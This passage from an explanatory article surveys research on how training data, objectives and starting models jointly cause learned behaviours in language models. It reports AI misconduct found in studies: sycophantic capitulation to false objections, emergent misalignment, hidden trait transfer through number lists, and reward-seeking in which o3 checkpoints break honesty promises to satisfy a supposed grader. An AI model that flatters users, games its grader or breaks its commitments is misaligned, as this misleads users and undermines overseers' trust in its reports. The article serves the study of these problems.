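They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse. Sarcasm features activated on mocking texts about many subjects. Much of the material came from blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters.

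Like a similarity score, this ranking identifies candidates for a removal test, but it does not show that the documents created the features. Vetter and colleagues used an open collection of similar text because the makers of the four models they studied have not published their pretraining data. They also lacked the resources to repeat pretraining without the documents, and nobody else has run that test.

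They did test whether such documents can cause misalignment when added in later training. For each of three models, they selected 1,000 documents, added a matching question to each document, and removed web clutter while keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same kind of documents, the rate for Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, and less than 10% of its answers were incoherent. New questions and answers based on random documents led to a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

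Ordinary human text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment in these tests. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the synthetic versions caused it because of their question-and-answer structure or because of a language model's phrasing.

They also conclude that the documents' content contributed the larger share of the misalignment. This treats a but-for drop, the fall in the rate when one factor is removed, as that factor's share. Replacing the selected documents with random ones lowers the rate by 6.5 points, and replacing the synthetic text with human text lowers it by 5.8. Together, the two drops exceed the 10.4 points available. For the missing combination, human text from random documents, they report only that misalignment stayed low. If that rate were zero, the Shapley value would give the content only slightly more than the form, 5.5 points against 4.9. The 5.8-point drop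 was also measured on a model that was often incoherent.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on data that presented AI differently, including one whose data was filtered to remove discussion of AI. Before any training on harmful data, the filtered model behaved better than most. But all four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The filtered text was evidently not necessary for emergent misalignment, though stories about human villains may well have remained in the data.

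*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses small artificial tasks so that the researchers could control all the pretraining data. They varied how much of that data showed the misaligned way of doing each task, then trained the models to do one task wrongly. When that task was easy, the pretraining mix had little effect on how far the misbehavior spread to other tasks. When it was hard, the ratio of misbehavior on other tasks to misbehavior on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 as the misaligned share of the pretraining data grew. The effect of the pretraining data depended on what the model learned later, so responsibility can't always be divided into fixed shares, even between two sets of training data.

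## What changes when the data stay the same and the objective or starting model changes?

Deletion and replacement experiments change the data and hold the objective and the starting model fixed. Several teams have recently tried the reverse.

### One dataset, eight objectives

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they objected with a message such as "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the percentage of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer. They used 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study got right at first.

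Each training run began from the same OLMo 3 checkpoint, a saved version of the model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The data were about 260,000 pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers without using the rejected ones. Contrastive objectives train it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Ai2 used for OLMo 3. The experiment also included six others.

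| Training from the same checkpoint | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

Imitation produced less than half the increase that DPO did, and every contrastive objective produced at least as much as DPO. The APO-Down figure is unreliable because about half of that model's replies to the objections contained no readable choice.

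This comparison does not fully isolate the objective. Imitation does not use the rejected answers, so switching from DPO to imitation also changes the data that reach the model. The training settings differed too. Imitation used five times DPO's learning rate and ORPO used eight times, while SimPO and IPO had their own values for other settings. KTO and APO-Zero, which apparently kept DPO's settings, came within two points of DPO. Some of the spread among the contrastive objectives may therefore come from the settings.

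Other runs in the same study show how much the rejected answers matter. In each, one language model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues always used DPO, and Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers in the first three runs below.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
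| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |

With Qwen3-14B as the source of the rejected answers, DPO produced less sycophancy than imitation did on the original data. The last row uses the same texts as the first with the labels swapped, and the sycophancy almost disappears. So the effect of DPO depends on the data, because it strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gave in to only 13.6% of the objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, but the model trained on the contrast between them became far more sycophantic than either.

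Across 15 such pairs, the log ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate. The relation has clear exceptions. For example, Qwen3-4B gives in slightly more often than Qwen3-14B, so rejecting its answers should have produced less sycophancy, but it produced nearly twice as much.

The preference pairs look harmless. Only 4% have more than one turn, only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and none of these shows a model giving in to a false objection. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

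The team also applied the probe-based filtering that had reduced another fault in OLMo 2 by 63%. Deleting up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs had little effect on sycophancy. The data could still be responsible, because they are highly redundant. Training on a random 75,000 pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B produced a sycophancy rate of 31.1%, about the same as the full dataset, while 10,000 pairs produced only 14.3%. The pairs are like the spring and autumn batches of ratings, except that there are thousands of batches.

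### Rater bias times optimization

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why optimizing a reward sometimes increases sycophancy and sometimes reduces it. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure the invented assistant's makers used. The usual objective combines the learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution to that objective is

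new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of optimization, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For a small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The change in how often the model agrees with the user is then approximately

β × Cov(A, r).

A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 otherwise. The covariance is over the answers the starting model would give, and it is positive when answers that endorse the belief have higher rewards on average than those that don't.

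Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model endorses it 20% of the time. Agreeing answers have a reward of 0.4 and correcting answers −0.1, so the average reward is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. If β is 0.5, agreeing answers get a weight of 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 and correcting answers get 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The new probabilities are 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so agreement rises from 20% to 24%.

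Because A has only two values, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the starting rate of agreement. This gives the same answer:

0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.04.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the raters. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A gap of 0.5 means that they choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. To first order, then,

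change in agreement ≈ optimization strength × p(1 − p) × rater bias.

This is a product, so the change is zero if the raters are unbiased, if there is no optimization, or if the starting model never agrees. In a sum, each term would contribute regardless of the others. With those three baselines, the 4 points are therefore all interaction, like the 80 points in the pure case.

The change is also zero if the starting model always agrees, since there is no room for an increase. This may explain why DPO barely changed how often OLMo 3 gave in when the objection named a specific wrong answer. The rate was 97.5% before DPO and 96.7% after. An engineer who tested only that kind of objection would conclude that preference optimization had no effect on sycophancy.

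Whether the starting model interacts with the other two factors, rater bias and optimization, also depends on the scale. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, the exact solution multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap). In the example, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.284 = 0.321, which is a rate of 24.3%. The multiplier doesn't depend on the starting model, so on a log-odds scale the starting model's effect is added to that of the other two factors. Rater bias and optimization still multiply each other, because without either one the multiplier is 1.

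Strong optimization can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that correcting answers all have a reward of 0, while a tenth of the agreeing answers have a reward of 3 and the rest have −1. Agreeing answers then average −0.6, so weak optimization reduces agreement, from 20% to 19.2% when β is 0.1. When β is 1, the few high rewards dominate and agreement rises to 36.9%. Two engineers who used the same ratings and starting model but these different values of β would reach opposite conclusions about whether optimization reduces sycophancy.

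Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those questions, while doing so reduced it on the rest. This supports the prediction about direction, although the experiment tested selection among finished answers, not training. A model trained by RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

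They also derive the smallest change to the objective that would stop agreement from increasing, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree. In the example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the raters' bias. Changing the objective would therefore prevent the drift even if nobody corrected the ratings. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

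Their account of where the bias comes from does not seem to fit OLMo 3, whose preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. The covariance result could still apply. Blank and colleagues point out that when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Because Qwen3-32B gives in to objections more often than Qwen3-0.6B, such a reward would favor giving in even if no pair in the data contains an objection.

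### Why bad advice spreads

The starting model can also determine which of several behaviors is learned from a dataset. From examples of bad medical advice, a model could learn at least two: giving bad medical advice only, or being harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn either one. The general solution reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbances better, and the direction representing it in the network's activations has more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining.

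Adding a KL-divergence term, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference distribution, to the objective made the model learn the narrow solution. So the bad advice alone did not make the misbehavior broad. Under the ordinary objective, the model learned the broad solution because it was easier to reach from what the model had already learned. The data, the objective and the starting model were each a but-for cause of the breadth, provided that a starting model without this tendency toward the broad solution could exist.

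Such a finding may depend on details of the data unrelated to harm. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. After the researchers removed that difference, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### Owls in the numbers

The clearest evidence that the starting weights matter comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They delete any answer that is not a plain list of numbers and train a "student" on the rest. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before the instruction, and after training it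 names owls as its favorite animal more often.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls. Neither an AI judge nor a model given the numbers in its prompt could identify the animal. Shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect, and it mostly failed when the student and the teacher came from different starting models. The same numbers can therefore make one student prefer owls but not another, depending on its starting model.

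They also trained a small network, the teacher, to recognize handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the ten digits and three more with no meaning, and it learned the digits using only the first ten. A student network started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned, from random noise alone, to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. When Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, the student recognized real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

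Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains how this is possible. It applies to a student that starts from the teacher's original weights, or close to them, and takes one small step toward imitating the teacher. To a first approximation, this step cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever inputs the student is trained on.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose that its output on some irrelevant input is 3a − b. The teacher's training has raised a by 0.2 and b by 0.1, so its output on this input has risen by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The student's output is therefore 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the usual rule for squared errors changes the student's weights by

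a: 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15

b: 0.1 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.05.

The student's b moved the wrong way. To see whether it moved toward the teacher on balance, we multiply each of its changes by the teacher's change and add the results:

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.025.

The sum is positive for any input because it always equals the step size times the square of the error, here 0.1 × 0.5². If the teacher learned its trait in one small step, any movement in the same direction also brings the student closer to the trait. The proof fails if the student starts from different weights, because the difference between the two outputs then reflects much more than what the teacher learned.

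The theorem covers only a single step and doesn't give the size of the effect. Kitkana and Arora found that over full training, 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly toward better digit recognition, though the average angle was very close to 90 degrees. When they removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned to match the meaningless outputs just as well. This is a but-for test of one direction of learning, with the data and starting weights unchanged.

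### More conditions for the same effect

In language models, a shared starting point does not guarantee that a trait will transfer. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, whose size depends on a number called the rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers meant to pass on a preference for wolves. The model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time before training, and 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights made the effect disappear.

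The rate also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). It was 50.4% when the tests used the same system prompt as the training data, which introduced the model as Qwen, and 19.9% when the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimizer also affects what the student learns. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in one direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. With the simplest optimizer, the student did not learn this shift, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each update. Adam scales the updates for each weight separately, which let the student learn the weaker signal.

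The animal preferences in open language models seem to be an artifact of LoRA, but LoRA can't explain the digit experiments, which trained every weight. Nief and colleagues also note that Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's training service, whose method is not public. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe report preference rates of almost 100% in one version of the model.

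Hadley and Gultepe also changed the starting weights directly, by adding random noise to them and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as evidence that the trait passes through accidental connections in the network rather than through any meaning in the numbers. But the noisy teacher also generated new numbers, so the data changed along with the weights.

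*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) varied the architecture. Each teacher had a hidden fault that made it confuse pictures of trousers with pictures of sandals. Students started from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the fault, and copied only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. The table shows the students' rate of confusion as a proportion of the teacher's.

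| Architecture | Proportion of the fault transferred |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, the standard type for images | about 0 |
| Small, narrow network with one hidden layer | 0.41 |
| Quantum neural network | 0.95 |

Here the architecture determined whether the fault got through at all. The middle figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.16, and these networks are tiny by current standards.

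Some hidden effects of data occur even when the models involved do not share a starting point. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) give a model an instruction, such as to answer in Spanish, and measure how much this raises the probability of the preferred answer in each preference pair relative to the rejected one. They then train another model only on the pairs with the largest increases. Each pair is only weakly related to the behavior, but training on thousands of them can produce it, even in a model from a different family. But when Blank, Ying and colleagues selected 25,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs this way to promote sycophancy, training on them gave nearly the same result as training on a random 25,000.

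### A sentence in the training prompt

Two teams published papers called *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. Both found that a sentence in the training prompt can change what a model learns from the same answers.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, or with one that called it helpful and harmless, the trained model did not show emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the bad code, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

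The other team, in a paper subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), tested this by training a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost no brevity but almost as much playfulness as from neutral prompts.

The misbehavior does not disappear completely. In the first study, telling the trained model "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that only mentioned writing insecure or even secure code did so to some extent. How well the method works also depends on the starting model. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a sentence works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted trait before training, but many sentences fail to bring it out, possibly because the starting model refuses harmful requests.

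The sentence is part of the training data in the broad sense, but an engineer who examined only the answers would miss it. If it is counted as a cause along with the optimizer, the learning rate and the rank of the added weights, the list becomes considerably longer than data, objective and architecture. The shares of responsibility then change too, just as they did when the ratings were divided into two necessary files.

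### Crossing the teacher with the text

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* goes further than the other studies in changing two factors at once. In its main experiments, each request combines one of three topics (medicine, finance or sports) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Models trained on bad answers for one combination later misbehaved more on the same task with a different topic than on a different task with the same topic.

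The researchers then used misaligned models as teachers and trained students from the same starting model in three ways. In imitation, the student copies the teacher's answers. In full distillation, it matches the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher only scores the words. The researchers filtered out harmful answers before imitation and full distillation. The table shows misalignment rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its rate before training was 6.7%.

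| Training method | Requests on many topics | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Moving from imitation to full distillation adds 13.9 points with the varied requests but only 6.2 with the math problems. Moving from imitation on the math problems to full distillation on the varied requests adds 45.9 points, of which the Shapley value assigns about 36 to the data and 10 to the method. The team also reports 28.0% for what appears to be the same run as the 31.8%, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

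Another experiment used full distillation on Qwen3-14B with text that the teacher did not write. It kept the requests fixed and combined two teachers with answers from two misaligned models.

| Teacher's bad training | Answers from the medical-tutoring model | Answers from the sports-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher changes the rate by 35 to 40 points, while changing who wrote the answers changes it by less than 4 points. The teacher is part of the objective in distillation because it supplies the probabilities that the student has to match. This experiment therefore makes the objective look far more important than the data, whereas the first made the data look more important than the training method. Both results are correct for the changes tested, but those changes differed in size. Math problems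 differ from everyday requests much more than one misaligned model's answers differ from another's, and switching teachers is a larger change than switching methods of copying.

Students that matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on correct, textbook answers to math problems had an average misalignment rate of 21.8%. With on-policy distillation, deleting the student's own harmful answers before each update made no difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, describes misalignment as the result of interactions between the training examples, the pretraining data and the training method. The two tables support that description better than they support any ranking of the three.

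### The full factorial experiment

A full factorial experiment trains a model under every combination of the factors, as in the eight invented runs for the flattering assistant. Blank, Ying and colleagues came closer to this design, perhaps unintentionally, by also training Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The table arranges their results by starting model, preference data and objective.

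| Starting model and preference data | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 with OLMo 3's pairs | 21.3% | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3 with Tülu 3's pairs | not run | not run |
| Tülu 3 with OLMo 3's pairs | not run | 28.6% |
| Tülu 3 with its own pairs | not run | 7.0% |

Tülu 3's sycophancy rate was 11.4% before preference optimization. DPO lowered it when trained on Tülu 3's own preference pairs, but more than doubled it when trained on OLMo 3's. Relative to the first row, replacing DPO with imitation lowers the rate by 10.3 points, and replacing the starting model lowers it by 3.0. Replacing the data lowers it by 21.6 points, but only the Tülu 3 runs show this. The interactions and Shapley values can't be calculated from these results because four of the eight combinations are missing.

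None of the studies above ran every combination of data, objective and starting model, and it is not clear that anyone has. Running all eight combinations with five random seeds each would take 40 training runs, which a well-funded laboratory could manage for models of this size.

Separating the architecture from the starting weights would be much harder. Weights fit only the architecture they came from, so an engineer cannot put OLMo 3's weights into Tülu 3's network. Researchers would have to pretrain a new model for each combination of architecture and pretraining dataset.

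Every additional factor with two options also doubles the number of runs, so including the optimizer and the training prompt would bring the total to 64 combinations. Statisticians often run only some of the combinations and assume that effects requiring many factors at once are negligible, but this is risky here because joint necessity is one of those effects.

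## Can objective and data be separated when training turns one into the other?

A full factorial experiment requires engineers to change the objective while keeping the data the same. They can do this when the data are a fixed set of answers. But often the data produce the objective or the objective produces the data, so changing one also changes the other.

### Ratings that become a reward

In the invented example, the ratings are training data for the reward model, but they influence the assistant only through the reward this model predicts, which is part of the assistant's training objective.

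The reward model with a single weight, θ, shows what happens to the ratings. Training with squared errors set θ, the extra points for agreement, to 2, the average of five ratings that included a 6. Suppose that the company now scores the assistant's answers by

reward = 1.5 × accuracy + θ × agreement,

where accuracy and agreement are each 1 or 0. When a user makes a false claim, an answer that corrects it earns 1.5 and an answer that endorses it earns 2, so training favors endorsement. Deleting the rating of 6 would lower θ to 1, and correction would win. Training the reward model with absolute errors would also set θ to 1. The 2 in the assistant's objective is therefore a joint product of the ratings and of another objective, the one that trained the reward model.

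An engineer who replaces a reward model with one trained on corrected ratings could say that she fixed the data or that she changed the objective. In the mixed case, both descriptions refer to the same training run, which lowers the rate from 80% to 10%. Whether the 70-point drop is attributed to the data or the objective depends on which description she uses.

The invented example avoids this ambiguity by adopting a convention. D covers what the ratings favor, and O covers whether the company optimizes hard for it or only imitates good answers. The convention is sensible, but no experiment could show that it is right.

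A reward can come from a program that checks the answer to a math problem, without any ratings. Preference optimization has no separate reward model, but the labeled pairs still determine what training pushes the model toward.

### Answers that become data

The opposite conversion happens in reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's own answers are the training data, so every reward-based update changes the data that come next. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where the data stay fixed.

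A company can also save the answers and fine-tune a later model on them. In the replacement experiments on Gemini, two habits depended on which model had written the answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call the habits they studied "hereditary traits". They add that a behavior becomes easier to pass on once a teacher model has it, for example through reinforcement learning. A reward used to train one model can therefore affect a later model that never trained on it.

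A model can learn a habit that the reward does not explicitly target. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the resulting models with wrong suggestions.

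| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions given | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

When suggestions are usually right, copying them earns reward, so training can make copying more common. The link between copying and being correct came from the data, and the reward reinforced the copying. Chance also mattered, since runs that differed only in random seed ended up at opposite extremes.

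Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation from evolutionary biology to track such habits. If a trait can be read off an answer, its change in one update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each answer's probability. The covariance result on sycophancy is a similar approximation. In that example, the update multiplied the probability of agreeing answers by 1.2 and that of correcting answers by 0.95, and the covariance equals the 4-point rise in agreement.

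In their experiment, the equation reproduced the measured change to within 0.016. But it does not divide the change between the reward and the data, because both help determine its factors. The starting model also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that predictions of how behaviors change in reinforcement learning are more accurate when engineers combine a behavior's earlier frequency with its advantage under the reward.

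### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's investigation *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a case that involved both the reward and the reused answers. The company's models had developed a harmless habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed this after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

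The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt explained part of the difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is good evidence that the reward favored such outputs, but it does not mean that the reward caused 76.2% of the creature mentions, or show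 how much higher the scores were.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. That is the most natural explanation, although the same pattern would appear if another part of training had favored creatures in both settings.

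The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of which contain creature words. The model then produces more answers with these words during training, and OpenAI uses some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples, which makes the words still more likely. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

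GPT-5.5 comes closest to a test of the loop. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit appeared without that personality's prompt. The increase can't be attributed to the fine-tuning data alone, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and the faulty reward may also have acted on the model directly. OpenAI reports no version trained with only the reward or only the creature-filled data.

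OpenAI's remedies do not separate the objective from the data either. The company retired the personality in March, which reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4 without retraining. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Changing the reward and the data together was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, since leaving either in place might have kept the loop going. But if the goblins disappear, nobody will know what either change would have achieved alone.

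### Tracing a single output

Feedback also makes it harder to define what one training example contributed. Suppose a model that learns by copying its own answers works like a bag that starts with one card marked "agree" and four marked "correct". Each answer is a draw from the bag, and the drawn card goes back with another of the same kind. If the first draw is "agree", the chance of agreement rises from 1/5 to 2/6. If three of the next nine draws are also "agree", the bag then holds 5 "agree" cards out of 15, or 33.3%.

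If we remove the card that the first draw added and keep the other nine, 4 of the 14 remaining cards say "agree", or 28.6%, so the first draw contributed 4.8 points. But without that card, the next nine draws would have come from a different bag. Repeating them from the original bag would leave 20% "agree" cards on average, which puts the first draw's contribution at 13.3 points. Both are but-for comparisons, but only the second includes the first draw's effect on the later data.

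Methods that score the outputs of a recorded training run can at best estimate something like the smaller figure. Stage-level attribution has the same limit, since it keeps the data of later stages fixed. Retraining with newly generated outputs measures the larger figure.

The scores may not yet achieve even that. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests that check whether existing attribution methods can find the outputs that taught a model a behavior in reinforcement learning. The behavior was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal introduced it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to its group. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the outputs could earn a large bonus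 for containing QZXBT. A good method should give its highest scores to the outputs that received this bonus.

In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal had confirmed by retraining that such outputs affect the rate of QZXBT answers. Removing them lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other outputs at random did not change it.

The attribution methods seemed to work at first. The table shows the proportion of top-ranked outputs that had received the bonus.

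| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient for producing QZXBT | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Size of the gradient, ignoring QZXBT | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A ranking that took no account of the behavior did about as well as one meant to find it. In this setup, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, and the bonus created differences within groups. The methods identified the steps at which the model was learning, but not which outputs within those steps had taught it the behavior. When Nautiyal restricted the test to those steps, every method was within 0.03 of chance.

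Scoring outputs one by one gave unstable results. Nautiyal generated new groups of answers from the partly trained models and tested whether the scores could distinguish answers containing QZXBT from others in the same group, after adjusting for each answer's fluency. On this test, 0.5 is chance. The three runs gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, but the second run's result fell to 0.53 on a fresh batch of answers from the same model. The gradient of the QZXBT characters alone was more consistent, so scoring words may work better than scoring whole outputs.

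Nautiyal attributes these failures to gradient size, fluency and variation between runs, not to feedback. Feedback is a further limit, since even a perfect score for the recorded outputs would miss the answers that the model generated only because of earlier ones.

### Models that learn about their grader

A model can also learn what its grader rewards and adjust its behavior to match, which researchers call reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this in OpenAI's o3, using checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded honesty while company leaders preferred finished tasks. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies coding tasks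 that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Promises broken | Grader said to reward honesty | Grader said to reward finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 24% | 40% |
| Late checkpoint | 9% | 87% |

The choice of documents made a difference of 16 points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one. More reinforcement learning lowered the rate under one set of documents and raised it under the other. From 24% to 87% is a rise of 63 points. Changing only the documents adds 16 points, and adding only the extra reinforcement learning subtracts 15, so the interaction is 62 points:

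87 − 40 − 9 + 24 = 62.

The Shapley values are 47 points for the documents and 16 for the extra reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the extra reinforcement learning lowers the rate unless the documents also change. The grader in the documents was fictional, so the actual objective was the same in both columns. A description of an objective is data, but here it had the kind of effect one would expect from changing the objective itself.

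Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints' sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences also tended to rise during training, while their sensitivity to other people's preferences changed little. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and could not. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always have this effect.

The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, spread evenly over 10 tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 100 updates, while the general strategy of working out what the grader checks can improve with all 1,000. With 100 tasks, the trick gets only 10 updates and the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In that setting, the less often a model reasons about reward at the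 start, the more varied its training must be before reward-seeking prevails.

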